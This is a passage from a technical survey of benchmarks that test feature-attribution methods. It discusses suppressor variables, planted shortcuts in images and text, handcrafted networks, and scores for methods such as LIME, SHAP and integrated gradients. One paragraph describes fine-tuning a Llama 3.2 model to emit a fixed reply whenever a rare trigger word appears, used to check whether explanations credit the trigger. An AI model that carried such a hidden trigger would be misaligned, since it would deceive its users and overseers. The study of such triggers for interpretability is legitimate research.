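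Pattern scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, as in the last row of the table above. FIRM measures how much the average output varies with the feature's value, which on this data is the same quantity on a different scale. Both come close to computing the answer key, since a pixel belongs to F_dep exactly when its covariance with the class is nonzero. Their success shows that the calculation works, but it is weak evidence that they describe models better than LIME does. The background noise is correlated across all 64 pixels, so the best model gives weight to many pixels outside the key. A method that reported those weights exactly would score poorly.

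Pattern also has a drawback that this benchmark could not detect. In the farm table, the rain model does not use umbrella sales, but Pattern would still credit them because they have a positive covariance with the model's output. Pattern would also reject the crate weight when explaining the model that uses it.

### Formulas for the credit that suppressors receive

Experiments leave open whether a method failed because of its definition or its settings. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, answered this with algebra. Their generator has two features. The first is the outcome (±1) plus noise, and the second is only noise. The two noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear classifier has the weights

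w₁ = α and w₂ = −αcs₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²)

With squared error as the loss, the permutation importances are

PI₁ = 2α + 2α²c²s₁²

PI₂ = 2α²c²s₁²

The suppressor's permutation importance is positive whenever the noise terms are correlated. In one of the paper's settings (c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5), the informative feature has a weight of 0.70 and an importance of 1.91, and the suppressor has a weight of −0.71 and an importance of 0.51.

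The paper warns that keeping only the top-ranked features does not solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. This happens with coefficients and with LIME, which approximately recovers them. Permutation importance always ranks the informative feature above the suppressor in this two-feature case, since PI₁ is larger by 2α, but the 8 × 8 images show that this no longer holds with more features.

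Gradients, integrated gradients, partial dependence plots and both versions of SHAP also give the suppressor nonzero credit. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, include changing the suppressor. Pixel flipping, which sets features to zero and records the loss in accuracy, credits it too. Researchers often use pixel flipping to grade other explanations, and methods that credit the suppressor would score better on such a test. Pattern and FIRM give the suppressor exactly zero credit. Shapley values can do the same if they divide the explained variance (R²) of the single fitted model, but not if the analyst refits the model for each subset of features.

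### Harder images and a rival explanation

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses non-linear tests because linear models hardly need explaining. Each dataset has 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels containing T- and L-shaped Tetris pieces. There are four classification tasks and three backgrounds: white noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels vary together, so a background pixel next to a shape can act as a suppressor by helping a network subtract the noise that lies over the shape.

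| Task | What separates the classes | Accuracy of the models | Weight of the signal, white → smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | T at top left or L at bottom right, added to the background | 86–100% | 0.03 → 0.02 |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, multiplied with the background | 86–100% | 0.64 → 0.04 |
| Rigid | T or L in any position, turned by any multiple of 90° | 89–100% | 0.575 → 0.375 |
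| XOR | Both shapes, with equal or opposite brightness | 99.9–100% | 0.1 → 0.1 |

Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods. Their scores include the share of credit that falls on the shapes and the earth mover's distance, which measures how much credit would have to move, and how far, to match the key. No method was best throughout. Most did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressors. The last column of the table weakens that conclusion, because the designers tuned the signal separately for each background to reach adequate accuracy. The signal kept the same weight across backgrounds only in the XOR task. In their paper on *EXACT*, a platform that collects these benchmarks, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) add that the amount of suppression is specified exactly for the 8 × 8 data but not for the XAI-TRIS images.

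On smoothed noise, a simple edge-detection filter outscored nearly all the explanation methods in the rigid and XOR tasks, even though it does not use the trained network. A high score on this benchmark therefore does not prove that a method reveals anything about the model.

Explanation methods may behave partly like edge filters. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version of the data, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. In the second version, the watermark was unrelated to the class but could act as a suppressor. They measured how much importance five explanation methods assigned to the watermarked area in test images. If suppression mattered much, the scores should have been clearly higher for networks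 trained on the second version than for those trained on the third.

The difference between training versions explained at most 3% of the variance in that credit, while the presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45%. Explanations highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarks. Misplaced credit in image benchmarks may therefore come from conspicuous edges as much as from suppressors. The highlighting may still have been correct, because the watermark did affect these networks' output. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when the researchers added watermarks to most dog images and few cat images at test time.

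### Methods that try to ignore suppressors

Recent methods mostly extend Pattern beyond linear models. In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) extend it to polynomial models and to models that add up a separate curve for each feature. They report significant improvements over popular methods on XAI-TRIS, using a version of the earth mover's distance that ignores missed features.

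PatternLocal, from Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, corrects explanations of single cases. It starts from a local linear approximation such as LIME's, then measures how each feature varies with the output of that approximation among similar training cases. The paper illustrates it with a generator that combines a suppressor with an interaction:

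x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

y = sign(s₁s₂)

The best classifier takes the sign of s₁s₂, where s₁ = x₁ − x₃ and s₂ = x₂ + x₃. Its slopes with respect to x₁, x₂ and x₃ are proportional to s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂, so at s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1 the suppressor x₃ gets as much credit as x₁. PatternLocal's corrected scores are proportional to s₂, s₁ and 0, so it drops the suppressor but keeps both interacting features, even though neither predicts the outcome alone. In a simulation with 2,500 cases, the suppressor's average score was close to zero.

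Whether the suppressor gets zero importance depends on how wide the neighbourhood is. The derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but within a very small region the features no longer vary together, so the correction returns the original slopes, including the suppressor's. A narrower neighbourhood therefore gives more local detail but less protection from suppressors.

On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in the XOR and rigid tasks, except in the rigid task with smoothed noise, where edge filters matched or beat it. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings against the known answers, separately for each dataset. This makes the comparison fair, but an analyst with real data has no known answers to tune against. PatternLocal also needs enough training data near each case, with the same features in the same places, so it suits standardised medical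 scans better than everyday photographs.

Martin and Haufe's causal method, cc-Shapley, transfers the suppressor's contribution to the feature whose noise it removes. It can also correct the score of a feature that is informative by itself. In one of their simulations, body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both raise two measures of blood sugar. Shapley values give a high index a negative score, because at a given blood sugar level, a high index makes diabetes a less likely cause of that level. This could be misread as evidence that being overweight protects against diabetes. cc-Shapley gives a high index a positive score. Besides the causal diagram, the method requires two fitted models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features.

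### When no feature is associated with the outcome on its own

All of these benchmarks assume that a feature deserves credit only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues call this the statistical association property and consider it necessary for an explanation to be useful in debugging, scientific discovery or choosing interventions. Under a strict reading, which requires each feature to be associated with the outcome on its own, neither input of an XOR function qualifies. The answer key would then list no features, and an explanation that credited the two inputs would be scored as entirely wrong, even though together they completely determine the outcome.

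In their account of scientific discovery, Haufe and colleagues describe the hope that explanations will identify unknown genes that cause a disease through a complex interaction, which classical statistics might miss. But if the interaction is pure, crediting those genes would violate the association property. In their linear study, Wilming and colleagues had left for future work the cases where the information lies only in dependencies between features. Martin and Haufe also accept that scoring features one at a time is not enough. Their example, a product of two coin flips, shows this if the coins take the values +1 and −1, but not with the printed values of 0 and 1, which produce an AND function.

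XAI-TRIS widens the criterion to count a feature if it is associated with the outcome or related to it "by construction", meaning that it belongs to the pattern the generator used to encode the class. For the XOR task, this gives a different key from the association test, although the paper states that the two are the same. In one class the T and the L are both bright or both dark, and in the other, one is bright and one dark. Each shape is bright half the time in either class, so no single pixel is associated with the class, and the association test alone would give an empty key.

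The wording "by construction" does not fully solve the problem, because the same data can be constructed in more than one way. A programmer could flip a coin for the brightness of the T, then make the L match it in one class and contrast with it in the other. The images would be statistically identical to those of XAI-TRIS. But the brightness of the T would be independent of the class and useful only for interpreting the L, like the wiring of the rain gauge, so a strict designer might exclude it as a suppressor. The additive generator avoids this ambiguity, because one can tell from the data which of the two features predicts the outcome by itself.

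The cc-Shapley scores also depend on how the data are generated. Suppose two ±1 inputs cause the outcome, which is their product. When the product is 1, each input gets a score of 0.5. Now suppose the outcome instead causes one of the inputs, a gauge reading, and the other input records the gauge's wiring, which is backwards in half the gauges. The reading then gets 0.5 and the wiring gets 0, although the three columns have the same joint distribution as before. Anyone publishing a benchmark that includes pure interactions therefore has to release its equations along with its data, and state which role a feature must play in those equations to earn credit.

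### Whether crediting a suppressor is an error

One objection to these benchmarks is that the model uses its suppressors, so an explanation that assigns them importance is faithful to the model. In the first example, a developer who deleted the crate-weight column because Pattern scored it zero would reduce the model's accuracy from 100% to 69%.

Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. The crate model's output equals the harvest, which is independent of the crate weight. If the farmer switches to heavier crates, the scale reading rises, but the model subtracts exactly the added weight, so the prediction stays the same. In that sense, the model has learned to disregard the crates.

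Each side is right about a different kind of change. Replacing the real crates changes both columns but not the prediction. Changing only the number in the crate column lowers the prediction by 2 for every unit added. The second kind happens in practice whenever somebody mistypes a weight or a sensor fails. A person responsible for the model has good reason to want a warning about it, but the warning wouldn't help someone looking for the causes of good harvests.

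An AUROC of 0.6 for LIME therefore means that its scores are a poor guide to which pixels are associated with the class. It does not mean that the scores misrepresent the logistic regression, which gave weight to suppressors because using them improved its predictions. Testing for misrepresentation would require comparing the scores with the model's weights, which are easy to read in a linear model.

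Wilming and colleagues suggest a compromise: keeping only the features that are both associated with the outcome and important to the model. This removes crate weight from the crate model and umbrella sales from the rain model, as someone studying harvests would want, but it also removes every feature in the XOR task.

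## Making sure the model uses the planted feature

A linear model's weights show whether it uses a suppressor. A neural network's weights are much harder to read, so a researcher who plants a feature in its training data needs another way to check whether the network relies on it. High accuracy is often not enough to show this. The *AttributionLab* network that ignored the central objects had perfect training accuracy, and testing it on one object at a time revealed the problem. The paper describes this as a case of the Rashomon effect, in which many models can predict equally well from different information.

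Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in an earlier benchmark. Its images showed dogs and birds on backgrounds that were perfectly correlated with the animal, and its designers counted only the background as correct. A network trained on these images was highly accurate when shown only the background, but also when shown only the animal.

### What determines which feature a model learns

*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) uses two small datasets built to study this. Each row is a point in the plane, and two binary labels, A and B, determine its position. B equals A in most training rows and is random in the rest. A network trained to predict A can therefore rely on B instead, but this fails on test rows where B is random.

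In the CIRCLES dataset, A moves the point left or right and B moves it up or down, so the points form four round clusters, each with a radius of 2. If the centres are 2.5 from each axis, a straight line separates the two values of A perfectly. If they are 1.5 away, the clusters overlap, and no rule based on horizontal position always identifies A. In the WINDMILL dataset, A determines which arms of a windmill the point can lie on, and B determines whether it lies near the hub or the tips. Bending the arms makes A harder to learn, while the boundary for the shortcut, B, remains a circle around the hub.

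On the separate circles, networks trained in the ordinary way didn't rely on the shortcut until about 99% of the rows followed it. On the windmill, networks relied on the shortcut more as the arms became more bent, and less as the networks grew or as more rows broke the link. On the overlapping circles, however, larger networks relied on the shortcut more, especially when few rows broke the link. This may be because only the shortcut could reduce the remaining training errors, and larger networks were better able to use it. A benchmark designer therefore can't count on a bigger network to learn the intended feature.

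Whether a network uses a feature also depends on how easily it can extract it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied this "availability" separately from how well the feature predicts the label. Deep networks relied on highly available features more than their predictive power justified.

Pure interactions are especially hard for a model to learn. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) points out that a parity is uncorrelated with every incomplete subset of its inputs, so a network has to identify all of them. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a network with one hidden layer can represent the parity of all the inputs, but that standard training fails to learn it even when the number of inputs is only moderately large.

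A competing shortcut makes this worse. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, favours a single spurious feature when the true signal is an XOR. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, often fail to learn certain highly complex features when shortcuts are present. The rain gauge with q = 0.75 has this structure, with the reading as the shortcut.

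### The problem of blame

If a model relies on umbrellas instead of rain, an accurate explanation of it will score badly against an answer key that lists rain. An evaluator who sees only the bad score can't tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls this the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle It*.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) pasted shapes onto textured backgrounds and trained a convolutional network to recognise the shapes. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, integrated gradients put 95% of its credit on the shape. When some shapes appeared mostly on certain backgrounds, the figure fell to 53%. The explanation method was the same, but the network had learned to use the background. A benchmark that always treated the shape as the correct answer would have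 given the method a lower score in the second case.

Deletion tests on natural images have the same weakness. Akhavan Rahnama describes a case in which LIME highlights a bird's body, but the network still predicts a bird after the body has been removed. This result counts against LIME in the test. The network may have relied on the background all along, in which case LIME was wrong, or it may be responding unpredictably to a strange image, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

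Checking the model's accuracy helps, but only in one direction. With q = 0.75, no model that ignores the wiring can be right more than 75% of the time, so an accuracy of 90% proves that the model uses both features. With q = 0.5 the limit is 50%, which makes a pure interaction hard to learn but easy to verify. (Tests with text shortcuts use two accuracy checks of their own, described in the next section.)

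High accuracy cannot prove that a model ignores a feature. On the data with a correlated copy of X₁, the best model without X₁ explains 84% of the variance. The mixed model explains 95%, so it must use X₁, but it gives just as much weight to the spurious copy.

### Making the planted feature necessary

Zhou and colleagues ensure that a network uses the planted feature by limiting how well anything else can predict the label. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, which they call label reassignment. A model that uses only the original content of the images then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5, this is no better than chance. The researchers then alter each image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to the positive ones. A model whose expected accuracy exceeds the limit must be using the alteration.

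The test sets had 200 images, and a model limited to 50% accuracy would have a probability below 10⁻⁴³ of getting 95% of them right, which rules out luck.

The effective region of an alteration is the set of pixels it changes. The answer key is the joint effective region, the union of these regions for all alterations in the dataset. It includes every region because a model can also use the absence of a mark. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network may classify an image as negative because the top is empty. An explanation that highlights the empty top would then be correct, but it would be marked wrong if the key included only the bottom watermark.

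The main experiment used photographs of easily confused bird species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with r = 0.5. Each dataset had one of five artefacts on its positive images: a blurred edge, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise or a watermark. Only 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, although the artefact was the only useful information. The researchers scored explanations only for those networks.

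No method consistently put nearly all of its credit inside the region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its credit in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would score 40%. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, but people need explanations most for artefacts they can't easily see.

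The score is strict towards methods that rate every pixel. If the region covers 10% of the image and its pixels score ten times as high as the others on average, the artefact would stand out clearly but get only 53% of the total credit. The bird can also slightly affect a network's output without changing the decision, and a faithful explanation of that output would give the bird some credit. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the maps are noisy than that they are wrong.

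In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised r from 0.5 to 1, making the birds informative again. They calculated that Shapley values would attribute at least 1.5 − r of a perfect network's accuracy to the artefact, or 70% at r = 0.8, and the remainder to the rest of the image. The credit SHAP gave the watermark clearly fell as r rose, but the credit it gave the other artefacts did not.

They also applied the method to beer reviews with random labels, changing every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Its attention weights determine how much each word contributes to its summary of the review. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the total attention weight. Rationale models, which select a few words and classify the review from those alone, selected the articles almost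 perfectly in most settings. But when only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, the rationales also included articles from the other half.

Label reassignment uses real photographs and real training, but the task is artificial. At r = 0.5 the task is only to detect the artefact, whereas in a hospital a stamp would compete with genuine signs of disease. The key also identifies only a region, so if a network used a small part of a noisy stripe, an explanation that highlighted a different part would still get a perfect score.

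*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) relies on a weaker safeguard. It places geometric shapes on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books and assumes that the network's decisions depend on the shapes.

### Setting the weights by hand

A researcher can avoid the uncertainties of training by writing the network directly. The main network in *AttributionLab* identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. It is built from units called ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. For whole numbers,

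I(x > i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x exceeds i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting two such detectors gives one that responds to a single number, and three of those recognise a colour from its red, green and blue values. Later layers count the pixels of each colour. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and its designers know that every pixel in the coloured patches counts equally.

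A method passes the test if its F1 score against this key is at least 0.5. The results often depended on settings. Integrated gradients passed when its baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), but failed with the usual black, (0, 0, 0). LIME's result depended on which program divided the image into segments. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. The designers describe the test as a sanity check. A failure proves that a method is unreliable for at least one network, but a pass does not show that the method works for other networks.

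They also used the network to check deletion and insertion tests, which remove or add pixels in order of importance and track the output. The insertion tests' rankings of methods correlated at only 0.42 with the rankings from the known answer. When the designers made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may, the correlation fell to 0.02.

XAI-Units pairs each of its tabular generators with a handcrafted network and also provides trained networks for comparison. Lee and colleagues applied the same explanation methods to both kinds. In one test, a binary feature changes the weight of a continuous feature, and in another it cancels the continuous feature's effect. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions for both tests (lower is better).

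| Method | Interacting, handcrafted | Interacting, trained | Conflicting, handcrafted | Conflicting, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| LIME, linear | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.179 | 0.253 |
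| LIME, lasso | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.092 | 0.113 |

The errors on interacting features depend heavily on the answer key. Suppose the continuous feature x has a weight of 1 when the binary feature c is 0 and a weight of 3 when c is 1. With x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 6. The key first sets x to zero, which lowers the output to 0, and then sets c to zero, which changes nothing. So x gets 6, and c gets 0, as it always does under this key even though it determines the weight of x. The reverse order would give c 4 and x 2. Shapley values average the two orders and give x 4 and c 2, which the benchmark counts as an error. Shapley sampling has nearly identical errors on the handcrafted and trained networks, which suggests that this mismatch with the key, rather than poor estimation, is their main cause.

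For conflicting features, the key removes the binary feature first. If x adds 2 to the output and c cancels it, the key is 2 for x and −2 for c, while the Shapley values are 1 and −1. The gradient methods give both features zero, because the cancellation pushes the handcrafted network's hidden units to a point where their slopes are zero. This is a real failure, but it was less severe in the trained networks. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units. A hand-built network has exactly known weights, but it may cause errors that are uncommon in trained networks.

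The artificiality of a handcrafted network can also expose faults that barely show up in a trained one. In another test, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should get no credit. On the handcrafted network, DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 and every other method had an error of zero. On the trained network, DeepLIFT's error was only 0.002. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied a normalisation step when explaining the final probabilities. DeepLIFT's designers recommend that step when explaining the raw class scores, and following their recommendation reduced the error to zero.

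The benchmark also includes a language model, which is too complex to write by hand. Lee and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to respond with a single fixed character whenever a prompt contained a rare trigger word. They tuned a second version more aggressively to respond reliably, which reduced its accuracy on maths problems from about 50% to 8%. The table shows the score for crediting the trigger word, where 1 is best.

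| Method | First version | Version tuned for reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.01 | 0.04 |

Feature ablation removes one word at a time and records the change in the output. If only the trigger affects the reply, ablation must assign all the importance to the trigger, so the perfect score is evidence about the model more than about the method. Integrated gradients does badly, probably because it evaluates the model at points between word embeddings, which correspond to no actual text.

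Both versions of the model gave the trained reply to the trigger in every test, but feature ablation scored only 0.08 on the first version. Removing other words must have changed that version's output too. The explanations may therefore have scored low on it partly because they correctly showed that it does not depend on the trigger alone.

Akhavan Rahnama prefers to take the key from a trained model that people can read, such as a logistic regression, where feature j contributes its weight times its value to the log odds. This avoids the blame problem, but success on a simple model may not carry over to a complex one. The key also depends on the baseline. For plot D in the rain model, weight times value is 6 for rain and 2 for fertiliser, while the interventional Shapley values are 2 and 1 because they are measured relative to the average.

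### Deriving the answer by removing parts

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues allow the network to learn whatever it likes and then measure what it learned. They remove one component Sⱼ from an input and use the change in the output as that component's true importance:

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without Sⱼ)

An explanation is correct if its scores match these values. In principle, this test works even if the model is poor, because the key describes the model rather than the generator.

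The method extends *FunnyBirds* (2023), a set of 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 bird species that differ in their beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. Because a program draws the birds, it can leave out the wings and show the background in their place. The original training images also include birds with missing parts, so such birds are not new to the network.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted this procedure to three kinds of data:

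- **Silhouettes.** They turned the birds into black-and-white shapes and dropped three species that had become indistinguishable. Removing a part sets its pixels to the background value.
- **Time series.** They traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded the distance of each point from the centre. To remove a part, they erased it from the picture and traced the outline again, keeping the same centre.
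- **Tables.** They used three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and removal lowers one feature by a single step.

The models had F1 scores of 0.89, 0.63 and 0.98, respectively. The researchers compared nine methods, including two versions of T-SHAP, a form of SHAP for time series. Two of the others are RISE, which hides random parts of the input, and LORE, which builds a small set of rules around each case. Similarity is the overlap between the explanation and the key, Σ min(eⱼ, gⱼ), where 1 is a perfect match. The AUC is a variant of AUROC that compares important pixels with randomly chosen ones.

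| Method | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, AUC | Time series, similarity | Tables, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 | – | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.52 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| LORE | – | – | – | 0.78 |
| T-SHAP, window | – | – | 0.42 | – |
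| T-SHAP, region | – | – | 0.39 | – |

On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity and the highest AUC. It uses image segments that separate the bird from the background, so it found the bird but not the parts that mattered. KernelSHAP used only 25 samples per image, which may be too few for a fair test. Its similarity on time series was near zero, probably because the experiment treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature.

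The key for tables resembles a slope and so favours the gradient. In the rain model, the key and the gradient both give rain two thirds of the importance and fertiliser one third on every plot. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used, gives rain all the importance on plot C because that plot got no fertiliser. Its similarity to the key there is 0.67, although it is correct by its own definition. RISE may have benefited from a similar resemblance in the time series test, since, like the key, it hides segments and observes the output. But it had no such advantage on silhouettes, where gradient methods scored slightly higher, so resemblance to the key does not explain every result.

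Removing one component at a time can identify a pure interaction, but whether it does depends on what "remove" means. For a model that computes XOR, setting each input to 0 gives these scores:

| X₁ | X₂ | Output | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Both inputs matter in every row, but the answer key leaves out at least one of them in three rows out of four, because setting an input to 0 changes nothing if it is already 0. Flipping each input instead would give both a nonzero score in every row. Averaging the absolute scores over all rows also identifies both inputs, but that produces a global answer key, and most of the methods under test explain single predictions.

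Even with flips, the key has only one number per feature, so, like Shapley values, it cannot show whether features work together. Flipping both inputs at once would show this. On a farm where the gauge reading and the wiring are both +1, flipping both leaves Z·P at 1 but lowers ½Z + ½P from 1 to −1.

Extending the key in this way would take little computation for the birds. Five parts can be present or absent in 32 combinations, so 32 predictions per image are enough to calculate exact Shapley values and every interaction between parts. A table with 20 features would need about a million predictions per row. The approach also requires a program that can redraw the input without a part. A photograph of a real bird does not show what was behind its wings, and there is no obvious way to remove a loan applicant's income.

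## Planted shortcuts in text and images

Adding a stamp to an X-ray or an extra word to a film review is much easier than redrawing a bird without its wings, and it leaves the rest of the data real. Researchers use these additions to test whether an explanation assigns importance to a known shortcut, whether it would reveal an unsuspected one, and whether it changes a person's opinion of the model. Explanations often assign importance to known shortcuts, but there is little evidence that they reveal unsuspected ones.

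### Three shortcuts made of words

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted invented tokens (words or parts of words) in real English text. They used three datasets: SST2, film review snippets averaging 20 tokens; IMDB, film reviews about ten times as long; and Toxicity, Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. The model has to label each text 0 or 1, and the planted tokens determine the label by one of three rules.

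| Shortcut | Planted tokens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | A "zero" or a "one" | The token gives the label |
| Token in context | A "zero" or a "one", plus a context token | The zero or one gives the label, but only if the context token is present |
| Ordered pair | A "zero" and a "one" | Whichever comes first gives the label |

To make each planted text, they copied a random text from the dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule. These texts made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some original texts and left the labels unchanged, so that a model could not reliably predict the label from one token alone.

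The ordered pair is a pure interaction, like XOR, if the features are which words appear and in what order. Both tokens appear in every planted text, so the presence of either one doesn't predict the label. The token in context is not a pure interaction, because the zero token partly predicts the label by itself. Suppose the zero token appears in 100 planted texts, all labelled 0, and without the context token in 100 original texts, half of them labelled 0. Then 75% of the texts that contain the zero token have the label 0, so it predicts the label as well as the gauge reading does at q = 0.75. The context token, like the wiring, doesn't predict the label by itself.

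Bastings and colleagues trained an LSTM and a BERT model on each of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. An LSTM reads text one token at a time while updating a memory, and BERT is a transformer from 2018. Both belong to an earlier generation of models, and BERT's 110 million parameters are few by today's standards.

They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. Every model was at least 99.7% accurate on new texts that all contained it. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Averaged over the three shortcuts, accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

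Neither check covers texts with only one of the two tokens. Every text in the planted test set contained the context token, so a model that ignored it and followed only the zero or one would also have scored 100%. An explanation that highlighted only the zero or one would describe that model correctly but get half the score. Training discouraged the model from ignoring the context token, but a test on texts with only one of the tokens would have ruled this out.

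### Precision at k and mean rank

Precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Averaged over a set D of texts, it is

p@k = (1/|D|) Σ |top_k(x) ∩ key(x)| / k

Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the shortcut's tokens. If the two tokens of an ordered pair come 1st and 15th, precision at 2 is 0.5 and the rank is 15. The best possible rank for a pair is 2.

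A language model represents each token as a list of several hundred numbers, so the gradient contains several hundred slopes per token. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, can reduce these slopes to a single score. Gradient × input instead multiplies each slope by the matching number in the token's list and adds up the products. The table gives precision at k for the film reviews, with one setting each for integrated gradients and LIME.

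| Model and method | SST2, single | SST2, context | SST2, pair | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient (L2) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
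| BERT, gradient (L2) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The best method depends on the model. The L2 norm scored at least 0.87 on all nine BERT tests, including those on Toxicity, but between 0.50 and 0.56 on the six LSTM tests with two tokens. Gradient × input scored perfectly on the LSTM tests with one token but poorly on BERT.

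A method that finds a single-token shortcut may still miss one that depends on a combination of tokens. For the LSTM on IMDB, the score for gradient × input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the shortcut changed from a single token to a token in context.

The LSTM's score of 0.50 with the L2 norm could mean that the model used only one of the two tokens. LIME's results on SST2 are evidence against this. Its average precision of 0.84 is possible only if it ranked both tokens above all other words in at least 68% of the texts. Since LIME removes words and observes the output, the model must have responded to both tokens in many of those texts.

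Mean rank adds detail to the LSTM's 0.35 with gradient × input on IMDB. Finding both planted tokens meant going through 212 tokens on average, compared with 161 for a random ranking. The random figure corresponds to texts of about 240 tokens, so one of the planted tokens usually ranked near the bottom. It probably had a strongly negative score, because gradient × input is signed and the ranking runs from positive to negative. Someone looking at a coloured heatmap might notice such a token, but it counts as a bad miss under both metrics.

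Small choices within a method mattered too:

- Averaging the slopes instead of taking their L2 norm lets positive and negative slopes cancel, and reduced precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46.
- Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had the same precision on BERT as gradient × input. With BERT's mask token as the baseline, precision on IMDB single tokens rose from 0.59 to 0.99.
- Raising the number of altered copies in LIME from 100 to 1,000 increased precision from 0.67 to 0.98 for BERT on Toxicity single tokens.

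Each result comes from a single training run, so a gap such as 0.80 versus 0.85 may be due to chance. The large reversals are more trustworthy because the nine tests used nine separately trained models of each kind. On BERT, the L2 norm beat gradient × input in all nine.

### Rarer shortcuts and later language models

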